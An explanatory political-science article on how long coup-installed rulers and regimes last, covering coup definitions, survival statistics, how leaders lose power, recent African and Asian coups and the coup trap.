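# How long regimes installed by coup last, why most lose power, and what AI could change

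## Coups, regimes and how survival is measured

A coup is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive, the person who heads the government. Rulers who gain office this way have no legal claim to it, and the officers around them have just seen a ruler removed illegally. Most lose power within a few years, but a minority stay for decades. AI could change how long they last, because soldiers, police and officials can desert a ruler, while machines doing their work might not.

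Any estimate of how long regimes installed by coup last depends on which events count as coups, whether survival refers to a ruler or a system of rule, and how researchers treat rulers who were still in office when the data ended.

### What counts as a coup

The definition above follows Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which presents a worldwide list of coup attempts. They compared fourteen earlier studies and found little agreement about who can carry out a coup. Samuel Finer, in a book on soldiers in politics, counted only coups by the armed forces, while Morris Janowitz included those by any organised faction. Powell and Thyne took a middle position, requiring the plotters to belong to the state apparatus but allowing them to be civilians, such as ministers or officials. They included civilians because people inside the government often start a coup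 and the army later decides whether it succeeds, so a list limited to soldiers' coups would overrepresent successes. Such a list would omit the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, which failed because he could not win over the military.

The attempt must also target the chief executive, break the law and be visible, but it need not cause any deaths. Plots and rumours do not count, partly because governments have reasons to invent them. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne concede that one week is somewhat arbitrary. They prefer it to asking whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, because nobody can be sure what plotters want. The officers who overthrew Mauritania's ruler in 2005, for example, held elections and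 barred members of the military from running. Studies of duration that use this rule therefore leave out plotters who held power for less than a week.

The earlier studies together listed 2,141 alleged coups. Powell and Thyne searched newspapers and other records and excluded roughly 810 of them, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened. The table gives their other main reasons.

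| Type of event | Events removed | Example | Why it is not a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot or rumour | 167 | Haiti, 2000: the government arrests eight senior police officers over an alleged plot | Nobody moved to take power |
| Rebellion | 153 | El Salvador, 1981: FMLN guerrillas open an offensive and urge soldiers to defect | No part of the government joined them |
| Self-coup | 52 | Syria, 1962: Premier Khaled el-Azm takes office legally, then reaches for powers beyond the constitution | The leader acted for himself |
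| Move against others in government | 46 | South Vietnam, 1964: officers dissolve the legislature and arrest politicians | The president kept his office |
| Popular uprising | 43 | South Korea, 1960: protests lead in the end to President Rhee's resignation | Nobody inside the government tried to seize power |
| Assassination from outside the state | 25 | Rwanda, 1994: the killing of President Habyarimana | The killers did not come from the government |
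| Foreign attack | 18 | Uganda, 1979: the Tanzanian army drives out Idi Amin | Foreigners were the main actors |

A self-coup (also autogolpe or autocoup) is an illegal extension of power or term by a leader already in office, so it prolongs an existing tenure. Coups differ from rebellions and uprisings in that the challengers come from inside the state, though the difference can be small. If South Korean generals had seized the presidency while the students filled the streets, the same crisis would have been listed as a coup. A coup can have foreign backing, provided that locals carry out the overthrow. Powell and Thyne count the 1953 removal of Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, although they think it unlikely to have happened without the CIA. The codebook for their data has a separate variable for most of these grounds for exclusion, so other researchers can put the rejected events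 back.

The coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, a study of autocratic leaders, defines coups more narrowly. At least one plotter must be a serving member of the military or security forces, and the target must be the leader who actually rules, not a figurehead. Powell and Thyne list the 1979 fall of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic, but the appendix excludes it because French paratroopers carried it out with a man who had already broken with the regime. The appendix does include Habyarimana's fall in 1994, which Powell and Thyne reject.

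Totals therefore need a date and a source. The original list had 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The tally in *coups and regimes*, from a later edition, is 491 attempts and 245 successes. In August 2026 Powell announced on the dataset's web page that substantial revisions were coming. He had just added a tentative entry for Niger. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that soldiers there clashed for several hours on 29 August with forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani. Tchiani had himself seized power by coup in 2023, so this was an attempted counter-coup, a coup against a ruler who came to power the same way.

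### Leader, regime and spell

A regime may survive the fall of the coup ruler who headed it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *New Data Set* (2014), catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime by the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policy. Leader tenure is the time one person stays in power. An autocratic spell is an unbroken run of years without democracy, and it may contain several regimes.

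Their example is Iran. From 1925 to 1979 two monarchs ruled, Reza Shah Pahlavi and then his son, and the Shah took the main decisions with a few advisers he had picked. The revolution of 1979 gave power to clerics under a supreme leader. They arrested most of the Shah's senior people still in the country, and the rules about who could rise to the top changed, so a new regime began. Ruhollah Khomeini led it first. Ali Khamenei followed in 1989 and held the post until a strike killed him on 28 February 2026, and in March his son Mojtaba became the third supreme leader, according to CBS News' *Iran names new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, Iranian state media reports* (2026). Iran has therefore had five leaders and two regimes in one spell. A researcher who measures spells will report more than a century of survival, while one who measures regimes will report 54 years for the monarchy and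 47 so far for the Islamic Republic. Khomeini's own tenure was ten years.

Two complications show how the rules work. Some observers regard the Mossadegh years of the early 1950s as democratic, which would break the spell, but Geddes and colleagues disagree because the Shah could still choose governments and open or close the political system at will. By their rules, the 1953 coup, which Powell and Thyne list as successful, ended a prime minister's tenure but not the regime or the spell. The second complication is that Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since he took over, and ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* describes growing influence for the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic Republic. If Guard commanders came to choose leaders and policy in place of the clerics, the coding rules would point to a new regime, even if the flag and titles stayed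 the same.

In the dataset, an autocratic regime begins when someone takes executive power by any route other than reasonably fair elections or lawful succession to an elected leader. It also begins when an elected government changes the rules to limit later competition, or when the military bars popular parties from elections or dictates policy in important areas. A self-coup by an elected president can therefore start a regime in this dataset, although the coup list excludes such self-coups. The regime ends when someone outside the ruling camp wins a competitive election and takes office, when force removes the government and a different group takes over, or when the rulers themselves markedly change who can lead.

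When a coup replaces one officer with another from the same inner circle, Geddes and colleagues record a change of leader and treat the regime as continuing. If the leadership group changes too, for instance from officers of one ethnic group to officers of another, they record a new regime. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* calls the first kind reshuffling coups and the second regime-change coups. Men with military backgrounds led Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, yet Geddes and colleagues count three regimes up to and including Colonel Hugo Banzer's. General René Barrientos ruled with a populist army faction and civilian groups, a junta of top commanders followed in 1969, and Banzer took personal control in 1971.

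Picking the wrong unit can reverse a conclusion. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors used data on spells and concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues reply that this evidence shows only that crises do not raise the odds of democracy, because the data did not record a collapse when a crisis brought down one dictatorship and another replaced it.

### Military, personalist and dominant-party regimes

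Geddes and colleagues classify regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. A regime is dominant-party if a ruling party controls them, military if the officer corps does so as a body, and personalist if one person does. The classification also includes monarchies, a few rarer forms and hybrids.

Geddes and colleagues code a regime as military when its leader is an officer whom other officers can constrain. They code a military strongman, an officer who has escaped that constraint, as personalist, along with similarly unconstrained civilian dictators. The coding combines several factual questions, including who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. Idi Amin was a general who took power in Uganda in a 1971 coup, but he shut most of the military out of decisions, and they code his rule as personalist.

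A rival dataset by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Raymond Vreeland classes every dictator who ever served in the armed forces as military. Anyone can replicate that test, and it produces more than twice as many years of military rule as the method used by Geddes and colleagues. They see the appeal of simple tests but want to study bargaining inside the ruler's circle, which military background alone does not reveal. They also acknowledge that their categories divide a continuum. Egypt and Tunisia before 2011, for example, were both close to the boundary between party rule and personal rule.

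Part of any link between personalist rule and longer tenure could come from how researchers code regimes. A ruler needs time in office before he can sideline or jail his fellow officers, so one who falls in his first year may look like the head of a military regime only because he lost power before he could do so.

### The ruling elite and the enforcers

Even a strongman rules through other people. The ruling elite is the small group of officers, officials and allies whose support he needs. Geddes and colleagues call it the leadership group, the few people who make the most important decisions, and stress that a leader must keep their support even though he can often influence who belongs. Enforcers are the soldiers, police and security agents who carry out his orders by force. Some people belong to both groups, such as a general who commands the palace guard.

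A ruler needs the enforcers because he cannot arrest a rival or hold a radio station by himself. He also needs the elite, because its members command the enforcers, run the ministries and can supply his replacement. Members of either group may defect, which here means refusing an order, standing aside or changing sides.

In Haiti in April 1989, the presidential guard and a member of the elite both helped the ruler, Lieutenant General Prosper Avril, survive a coup attempt. Four officers seized Avril before dawn and drove him to the airport to deport him, but his guardsmen rescued him there and took him back to the palace. According to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, the attempt collapsed when Major General Hérard Abraham, a former foreign minister, turned down the rebels' offer of the presidency.

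Enforcers can also come from abroad. In Niger in August 2026, Russian paramilitaries helped loyal troops put down the revolt. An analyst interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) judged that it left Tchiani's junta weaker and more dependent on Russia. Rulers who fear their own side take precautions known as coup-proofing. In Haiti under François Duvalier, for example, the most powerful security forces were outside the normal military chain of command.

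### Hazard, hazard ratio and censoring

The basic measure of survival is the hazard: the chance that a leader or regime still in power falls in a given year. Those who have already fallen drop out of the calculation. If the hazard is the same every year, call it *h*, two short formulas follow:

- share still in power after *t* years = (1 − *h*)^*t*
- mean duration = 1/*h* years

If 100 hypothetical rulers each face a hazard of 25 percent a year, 25 fall in the first year and 75 remain. A quarter of those 75 fall in the second year, leaving about 56. After ten years, 0.75^10, or 5.6 percent, remain, so five or six rulers are still in office. The mean time in office is the sum of the shares in office at the start of each year, 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625 and so on, which approaches 1/0.25, or four years. This counts the year of the fall as a full year. More than half of the rulers have fallen by the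 end of the third year, but a few long survivors pull the mean up.

The hazard ratio compares the hazards of two groups. If a second group of rulers has a yearly hazard of 12.5 percent, the ratio is 0.5, meaning they are half as likely to fall in any year. Their mean duration is twice as long, at eight years, but after ten years 26 of every 100 are still in office, nearly five times as many as in the first group. A modest change in yearly risk can greatly change how many rulers last a long time.

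Real hazards are rarely constant. A ruler may grow safer as he removes rivals. A group's hazard can also decline even if no ruler in it becomes safer, because the weakest fall early and leave a growing share of stronger ones.

Censoring occurs when a study's data end before some of the regimes in it do. In Geddes and colleagues' data, 54 dictatorships were still in power in 2010, so only their minimum duration was known. The Islamic Republic, for example, had lasted 31 years by then. Leaving such cases out would discard some of the most durable regimes, and treating 2010 as their end would understate how long they lasted. Researchers usually count each one as at risk of falling for every year it was observed, then stop counting it after that without recording a fall.

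Measured survival also depends on which exits are counted. When Geddes and colleagues compute how often leaders fall, they exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions. They also include only leaders who were in office on 1 January, and note that true failure rates are therefore higher. In Bolivia, Juan Pereda took power from Banzer in a coup on 21 July 1978 and lost it in another on 24 November, so a count of leaders in office each 1 January omits him.

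## How long coup leaders and their regimes have lasted

Leaders installed by coup who survived their first six months have stayed in office for about 6.6 years on average, though a few long reigns pull that average up. Of 154 such leaders, 61 were still in office and under observation five years later. These figures come from *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024), a University of Essex doctoral thesis that compares coup-installed leaders with leaders who prolonged their rule by self-coup. The self-coup leaders averaged 9.4 years.

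### Leaders who came to power by coup

Zhu counts as coup-installed anyone who reached office through a successful coup, including people the plotters appointed afterwards. Zhu measures these leaders' tenure from the day they took over, and a self-coup leader's from the day his lawful term should have ended. Vladimir Putin's tenure therefore starts in 2008, which leaves out his first eight years as Russia's president. Leaders who took power in a coup and later carried out a self-coup stay in the coup group throughout. One example is Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who removed Tunisia's president in 1987 and scrapped the term limit by referendum in 2002. Counting such long reigns entirely in the coup group probably narrows the gap between the two groups' average tenures.

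The thesis also reports how many leaders remained under observation at five-year intervals:

| Years since the clock started | Coup-installed leaders | Self-coup leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 (40%) | 41 (68%) |
| 10 | 32 (21%) | 19 (32%) |
| 15 | 19 (12%) | 11 (18%) |
| 20 | 14 (9%) | 9 (15%) |
| 30 | 3 (2%) | 2 (3%) |

A leader drops out of these counts when he leaves office for any reason or when the data end while he is still there, so the percentages slightly understate how many leaders lasted that long. The counts imply that about 17 percent of coup-installed leaders dropped out per year in the first five years, 12 percent in the next five, 10 percent in the five after that and 6 percent between years 15 and 20. The rate may have fallen because the survivors grew safer or because the weakest had already gone, but it is not possible to tell which from the counts alone.

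Two of Zhu's choices affect how to interpret the 6.6-year average. The first is to leave out every leader who held office for fewer than 180 days. Zhu reasons that many of them were interim figures who never consolidated authority, and that including them would inflate the risk for the coup group. This is defensible in a study of established rulers, but it removes the earliest failures from an account of what happens to people who seize power. It excludes Juan Pereda, for example, who ruled Bolivia for four months. Adding 20 hypothetical leaders who lasted three months each to Zhu's 154 would cut the average from 6.6 years to 5.9.

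The second choice is which exits to count as failures. Zhu records a leader as ousted if a coup, an assassination or pressure to resign ended his rule. Zhu censors leaders who left through electoral defeat, the end of a term, voluntary resignation or natural death, treating the data as if it ended when they left. Of the 152 coup-installed leaders in the statistical models, 75 were ousted in this sense. The other 77 left in some other way or were still in power when the data ended.

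Those 152 leaders served 998 leader-years, or about 6.6 years each, and 75 removals in 998 years is a hazard of 7.5 percent a year. If forced removal were the only way out and the hazard never changed, the mean tenure would be about 13 years. The actual mean is half that because other exits were about as common as forced ones. Censoring those other exits assumes that the leaders who left peacefully would otherwise have faced the same risk as those who stayed. A general who calls elections because he expects his colleagues to overthrow him violates this assumption, and censoring his departure makes coup rulers look safer than they were.

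An online draft of the same chapter, *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, gives an older figure of 10.8 years for self-coup leaders, and one passage of the final thesis still mentions an older gap of about five years between the groups. The final averages differ by just under three years.

### Entry by coup and type of regime

A raw difference in tenure does not show that the coup caused it. Coups tend to happen in poor and violent countries, where any leader might fall sooner. To separate these influences Zhu uses Cox models, which express a leader's hazard as a baseline multiplied by the effect of his circumstances:

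- hazard at time *t* = baseline hazard at time *t* × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as having come to power by coup, and exp(*b*) is its hazard ratio. The method needs no assumption about how the baseline changes over time. Whenever one leader falls, the model compares him with all the others who were still in office after the same length of time.

The sample covers 1,716 leaders of all kinds, including democratic ones. Zhu ran one model that uses each leader's circumstances on taking office and another that updates them every year. Both control for regime type, income, economic growth, population, political violence and a score for how democratic the country is.

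| Comparison | Hazard ratio, circumstances fixed at entry | Hazard ratio, circumstances updated yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Coup-installed leaders against leaders who entered by regular means | 1.77 | 1.26 (not significant) |
| Self-coup leaders against leaders who entered by regular means | 1.21 (not significant) | 1.22 (not significant) |
| Leaders of military regimes against leaders of dominant-party regimes | 2.64 | 3.17 |
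| Leaders of personalist regimes against leaders of dominant-party regimes | 1.70 | 1.78 |

Before any adjustment, coup-installed leaders lost power by force about three times as often per year as leaders who entered by regular means (7.5 percent against 2.4 percent). The ratio falls to 1.77 in the first model and to 1.26 in the second, where the difference could be due to chance. Zhu prefers the second model because a country's economy and level of violence change while a leader is in power. Zhu concludes that how a leader took power does not independently predict how long he lasts, and that the type of regime matters far more.

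That conclusion is probably too strong. The standard error on the hazard ratio of 1.26 implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.9 to 1.8, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a hazard three-quarters higher. The control for regime type is a more serious problem. Most military regimes begin with a coup, so comparing coup leaders with other leaders in the same type of regime removes one of the main ways a coup could shorten a leader's tenure. The 1.26 estimates only the part of the coup's effect that does not come through military rule.

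Part of the 3.17 ratio may come from how regimes were coded, since a ruler who falls early can look like the head of a military regime. Even so, the ratio is large, with an interval from about 2.1 to 4.8, and separate data on regimes show a difference in the same direction.

### How long the regimes last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, introduced the data on 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010. It found that leaders were ousted after about seven years on average, and that regimes lasted about twice as long. About 45 percent of leadership changes also ended the regime. In the rest, someone from the same group took over.

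About 13 percent of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies. If that rate stayed constant, military regimes would last 7.7 years on average, and half would fall within about five years (ln(0.5)/ln(1 − 0.13)).

| Group | Yearly rate of failure | Mean duration | Half-life | Still in power after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes | 13% | 7.7 years | 5 years | 25% |
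| Leaders of military regimes | 16–20% | 5–6 years | 3–4 years | 11–17% |
| Monarchies | 2% | 50 years | 34 years | 82% |
| Monarchs | 5% | 20 years | 14 years | 60% |

The first column of numbers comes from the data, and the other three are calculated from it. The two figures for leaders of military regimes depend on which list of leaders Geddes and colleagues used. There were few monarchies, and only 12 collapsed in the whole period, so their rate is less certain than it looks. Personalist regimes and their leaders fell at similar rates, as one would expect when a regime depends largely on one man. Dominant-party regimes lasted longer than military ones and changed leaders more often than they collapsed.

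Half of all the autocratic regimes had ended within 14 years, but the median for military and personalist regimes taken together was 8 years. That is longer than the five-year half-life for military regimes alone because personalist regimes fail less often.

These durations all depend on how finely researchers divide history. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) lists more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories since 1789, and treats smaller changes in the rules of power as the start of a new regime. For the years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues count 487 (280 autocratic and 207 democratic), so the regimes in the Djuve data last little more than half as long on average. Djuve and colleagues divide Iran's 54-year monarchy into three regimes of roughly 16, 12 and 25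 years, because they judge that the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953 each changed how the country was governed. They also count short transitional governments as regimes, since merging them with the regimes before or after would overstate how long regimes last.

### Regimes that began with a coup

The averages above, including the 14-year median, cover every autocracy in the data, including regimes that began with a coup, centuries-old monarchies, and parties that won an election and then rigged the next. According to *Paths to Power*, Majalla's review of a later book by the same researchers, 45 percent of the 280 regimes, or about 126, began with a coup.

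Regimes classified as military only partly overlap with those that began in coups. Idi Amin's regime in Uganda and Hugo Banzer's in Bolivia both began with coups but count as personalist. Some coup-born regimes also built ruling parties and became harder to dislodge. The median of eight years for military and personalist regimes combined is probably the closest available estimate of how long a regime that starts with a coup lasts, and it could be off by several years in either direction.

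Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue in *How Dictatorships Work* that the habits of the group that seizes power carry over into the government it forms. In their account, officers have the weapons and chain of command to take a capital, and they make decisions technocratically, but they have little practice in the bargaining needed to hold a coalition together. A party that wins office and then shuts out its rivals knows how to bargain, buy support and mobilise voters, but it usually lacks weapons and discipline.

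Sudduth and Bell's *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (2018) covers the 773 people who took control of a non-democratic government between 1950 and 2016 and held it for at least a week. Of these, 203 entered by coup: 108 by a coup that changed the regime and 95 by one that only replaced its leaders. They argue that overthrowing a regime takes a strong and loyal following, and that potential rivals notice this. An officer who only displaces a colleague shows much less support, and may even reveal that the ruling group is divided.

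Their estimates support this. Leaders who had forcibly replaced a regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who had come to power irregularly within an existing one. This advantage applied to removal by outsiders, meaning rebellions, mass protest and coups that change the regime, and it was greatest at the start. In the first year, the odds of such a removal, relative to staying in power, were about 13 times as high for leaders who had risen within a regime, though this figure is imprecise, with an interval from about 5 to 37. The model's coefficients imply that the ratio falls to about 4 by the fifth year and about 2 by the tenth.

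Replacing the old regime gave leaders no clear protection against removal by insiders, such as in a reshuffling coup. Proof of a ruler's strength deters people who would have to fight his supporters, but it does little to deter a supporter who wants his job.

Both groups in this comparison include people who were not coup leaders. The group that replaced regimes includes 27 rebel leaders and 4 protest leaders alongside the 108 who led or followed a coup. The other group includes 88 people whom a government chose during a crisis, such as Hosni Mubarak after the assassination of Anwar Sadat. Since rebel armies often produce unusually secure rulers, the rebel leaders may account for some of the first group's advantage.

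### How rulers and regimes lost power

Sudduth and Bell also recorded how each of the 773 leaders left office. Theirs is the fullest count available for autocracies, but only about a quarter of the leaders had come to power by coup.

| How the leader left | Leaders | Share of all 773 |
|---|---|---|
| Election, handover or resignation without force, including ill health | 386 | 50% |
| Coup that reshuffled the leadership | 83 | 11% |
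| Coup that changed the regime | 66 | 9% |
| Natural death in office | 53 | 7% |
| Mass protest | 31 | 4% |
| Rebellion | 28 | 4% |
| Overthrow by a foreign state | 24 | 3% |
| Assassination | 19 | 2% |
| Removal through legal procedures | 19 | 2% |
| No exit recorded | 64 | 8% |

Most of the 64 without a recorded exit were presumably still in power when the data ended. Placeholders, who held the title briefly while others arranged the succession, inflate the first row. Sudduth and Bell identified 93 of them and left them out of their main models, noting that including them makes voluntary resignation look more common.

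The share of leaders removed by coups depends on which leaders are counted. Coups removed 149 leaders, who make up 19 percent of all 773 leaders, 21 percent of the 709 whose exit is known, and 55 percent of the 270 who were forced out. Other researchers' figures differ for the same reason. Zhu cites work by Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein that attributes about a third of all exits in autocracies to coups, and work by Milan Svolik that attributes more than 63 percent of the unconstitutional removals of dictators to coups.

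The most quoted figure comes from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, in which coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits, or 66 percent. Archigos covers leaders of every kind, so the 246 include elected presidents whom soldiers overthrew. The figure also leaves out regular exits, so it does not give the chance that a coup ruler will fall to another coup. Reading it that way overstates the danger from counter-coups and understates the number of rulers who step down.

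How regimes end also varies by type. Geddes and colleagues separate coerced endings (coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions) from those that came through elections or rule changes by insiders. Coercion ended more than 80 percent of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60 percent of the dominant-party regimes. Military regimes more often ended without coercion. Their 13 percent yearly failure rate therefore includes many cases in which officers negotiated their exit, as well as those in which rivals forced them out. Military rule is short partly because officers choose to give it up.

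Coups stand out more over a longer period. Djuve and colleagues find that coups are the most common way regimes have ended since 1789, if military coups are combined with those by courtiers or party members. These coups came in waves, peaking in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and above all the 1960s and 1970s. When crowds fill the streets and the army then removes the ruler, coders for these counts must judge whether an uprising or a coup was the main cause. Djuve and colleagues also record every process involved in a second variable, so that others can redo the count.

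Democracy followed only 10 percent of successful coups against autocrats between 1946 and 2012, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*.

### The coups since 2020

The figures for regimes stop in 2010 and those of Sudduth and Bell in 2016, so neither covers the run of coups that began in Mali in August 2020. Counting that one, eleven coups had succeeded in nine countries by November 2025. Chad is a borderline twelfth case. When President Idriss Déby died of wounds from the front in April 2021, a military council under his son Mahamat took over and set aside the constitutional successor. The council seized the office illegally, but it did not remove a living president.

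Two of the rulers in the table, Bah Ndaw in Mali and Paul-Henri Damiba in Burkina Faso, lost power to counter-coups after about eight months each, long enough to pass Zhu's 180-day test. Assimi Goïta, who removed Ndaw, had led the first Malian coup and served as Ndaw's vice-president, so the second coup looks like a reshuffle within one regime. The coup leaders in Gabon, Guinea and Chad later ran for president and won. An incumbent's election victory does not end a regime under the coding rules of Geddes and colleagues.

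For rulers who had not fallen, the last column gives a firmly dated event, which does not prove the ruler still held office in October 2026.

| Date of coup | Country | Who took power | Outcome or latest dated event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2020 | Mali | Assimi Goïta's junta, then Bah Ndaw as transitional president | Goïta removed Ndaw on 24 May 2021 |
| 1 February 2021 | Myanmar | Min Aung Hlaing | Held elections in stages from December 2025 |
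| 20 April 2021 (borderline) | Chad | Mahamat Déby | Won the presidential election of May 2024 |
| 24 May 2021 | Mali | Assimi Goïta | Received a renewable five-year term without an election in July 2025 |
| 5 September 2021 | Guinea | Mamady Doumbouya | Won the presidential election of December 2025 |
| 25 October 2021 | Sudan | Abdel Fattah al-Burhan | At war with the Rapid Support Forces, a rival force, from April 2023; his army retook Khartoum in March 2025 |
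| 24 January 2022 | Burkina Faso | Paul-Henri Damiba | Ibrahim Traoré removed him on 30 September 2022 |
| 30 September 2022 | Burkina Faso | Ibrahim Traoré | Extended his rule by five years in May 2024 |
| 26 July 2023 | Niger | Abdourahamane Tchiani | Survived an attempted counter-coup on 29 August 2026 |
| 30 August 2023 | Gabon | Brice Oligui Nguema | Won the presidential election of April 2025 |
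| 14 October 2025 | Madagascar | Michael Randrianirina | Took the presidential oath on 17 October 2025 |
| 26 November 2025 | Guinea-Bissau | Horta N'Tam | Took office on 27 November 2025 for a one-year transition |

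## Why one coup makes the next more likely

Many countries have had repeated coups. Soldiers in Burkina Faso (Upper Volta until 1984) overthrew their rulers in 1966, 1980, 1982, 1983 and 1987, and twice in 2022. Political scientists call this pattern the coup trap. One successful coup raises the chance of further coups in the same country, including against the leader it brought to power.

Such a series could arise in two ways. Each coup might make the next one easier, or the country might have lasting weaknesses, such as poverty, that would have produced all of them anyway. If each coup makes the next easier, the danger to a new ruler should fall once he gets through the first years, but if lasting weaknesses are the cause, time alone will not make him safer.

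### Poverty and the trap

Later work on the coup trap builds on *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990), which covers 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Its data on political events come from the *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators*, and its real income estimates, by Robert Summers and Alan Heston, adjust for price differences between countries.

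Londregan and Poole's main difficulty was that poverty and coups may cause each other. Poor governments may be easier to overthrow, but a coup may also frighten off investors and leave the country poorer. Simply comparing coup rates in rich and poor countries would mix the two effects. The two researchers therefore estimated two relationships together, one for the probability that a coup overthrows the government and one for income growth. This prevents poverty caused by coups from counting as evidence that poverty causes coups.

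Londregan and Poole (1990) found that low income strongly raised the probability of a successful coup. A past coup raised it further, even after they accounted for the effects of coups and income on each other. Coups had no clear effect on later growth, so on their account a coup makes the next one more likely without making the country much poorer. They also concluded that authoritarian rulers have a selfish reason to promote growth, since a poor economic record may lead to their removal.

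### What later tests confirmed and dropped

Later researchers have confirmed the raised risk after a coup more firmly than the effect of income. Collier and Hoeffler (2005) found both effects in Africa, where low income and slow growth were associated with coups and one coup made others much more likely. *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap* (Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán 2014), which covers 18 Latin American countries over the twentieth century, also reports that recent coups put incumbents at greater risk, and that the cycle ended where parties could compete openly for office. In *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, Lehoucq (2026) extends the record to more than 320 coup attempts between 1900 and 2014, slightly less than half of which succeeded. He argues that the formal and informal rules of political competition decide which countries get caught in repeated coups.

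Each of these studies uses a limited number of statistical models, and a result can depend on which other variables the researcher included. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, tried to avoid this problem by testing 66 causes of coups suggested in 42 earlier studies. They ran more than three million regressions on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every model included the seven most common variables, which cover income, growth, democracy and past coups, and the models covered every possible combination of up to three of the other 59. They called a variable robust if more than 90 percent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero.

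One set of models compared countries within the same region, and a second set compared each country only with itself at other times.

| Variable | Countries compared within a region | Each country compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Any earlier coup since 1950 or independence | Robust, raises risk | Not robust |
| Time since the last coup | Robust | Not robust term by term, but jointly significant |
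| Slow growth in the previous year | Robust, raises risk | Robust, raises risk |
| Income per head | Not robust | Not robust |
| Democracy | Not robust | Not robust |

In the regional comparison, an earlier coup added about 1.3 percentage points to the monthly probability of an attempt. That is a large effect, because the average risk was under 1 percent a month (the typical model covered some 48,000 country-months with at most 465 coups).

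The right-hand column should help to separate the two explanations of the trap. If coups are merely a sign of lasting national weaknesses, an earlier coup should stop predicting new ones once each country is compared only with itself, and it did. But the test is weak because the variable changes at most once per country, from no to yes, and Gassebner and colleagues attribute the result to this lack of variation. The test is also biased against finding a trap, because the period before a country's first coup always ends in a coup and so looks more dangerous than it was. The time since the last coup is more informative because it changes every month, and its terms remained jointly significant. The trap most likely reflects both lasting national weaknesses and an effect of recent coups that wears off, but these models cannot show how much each contributes.

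The findings on whether income predicts coups conflict less than they seem to. Londregan and Poole studied successful overthrows, while Gassebner and colleagues counted every attempt. Sudduth and Bell found a clear effect of income only on regime-changing coups. Their coefficients imply that doubling a country's income per head cuts the yearly odds of such a coup by about 30 percent. The effect on reshuffling coups was smaller and could be due to chance.

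Later research gives less support to Londregan and Poole's finding that coups do little harm to growth. Tucker and Aya (2026), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimate that a coup reduces growth by around 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the next five years, and that economic sanctions are an important reason. Grier, Grier and Moncrieff (2025), in *Uncertain Times*, estimate that income per head is 10 to 12 percent lower five years after a successful coup. They attribute most of the fall to lower investment, weaker rule of law and more repression. Gassebner and colleagues cite work by Erik Meyersson that attributes the damage to successful coups against democracies, so a counter-coup against a junta may do less damage.

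Slow growth probably explains little of the coup trap, even if coups slow growth and slow growth invites coups. In the regional models, a 2.3-point fall in growth adds only about 0.03 points to the monthly risk of a coup, while an earlier coup adds 1.3 points. This would hold even if the true effect of growth were several times larger. Slumps can still bring down a weak ruler, but most of one coup's effect on the chance of the next must come through something else, and the best candidate is what officers expect one another to do.

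### An officer's decision

Consider an officer whom plotters ask to join a counter-coup. Gassebner and colleagues describe plotters as people who weigh the expected payoff of a coup against that of leaving things alone, and the same calculation works for him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining a successful coup is worth 10 to him and staying loyal is worth 2. Joining a coup that fails costs him 8, because he may lose his career, his freedom or his life. If *p* is the probability of success, he joins when:

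- 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) > 2
- which simplifies to *p* > 10/18, or about 56 percent

About half of the coup attempts recorded worldwide since 1950 have succeeded. An officer who knew only that would put the chance of success, *p*, at about 50 percent and stay loyal.

Now suppose the officer doesn't know what kind of army he serves in. Coup attempts succeed 30 percent of the time in a loyal army and 70 percent of the time in an opportunistic one, whose officers go along with whoever seems to be winning. He thinks the two equally likely, so he estimates a 50 percent chance of success. Then a coup succeeds. Because success is more common in opportunistic armies, he raises the probability that he serves in one from 50 to 70 percent. His estimate for the next attempt becomes 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30, or 58 percent, which is just above the threshold at which he would join a plot. His pay, his opinion of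 the ruler and the balance of weapons have not changed. Had the coup failed, his estimate would have dropped to 42 percent.

Loyalty is seldom as safe as the example assumes, because the winners of a coup may dismiss or jail officers who backed the loser. If staying loyal is worth −4 to the officer when the ruler falls and still worth 2 when the ruler survives, his threshold drops from 56 to 42 percent. He would then join at even odds, even without a recent coup to encourage him.

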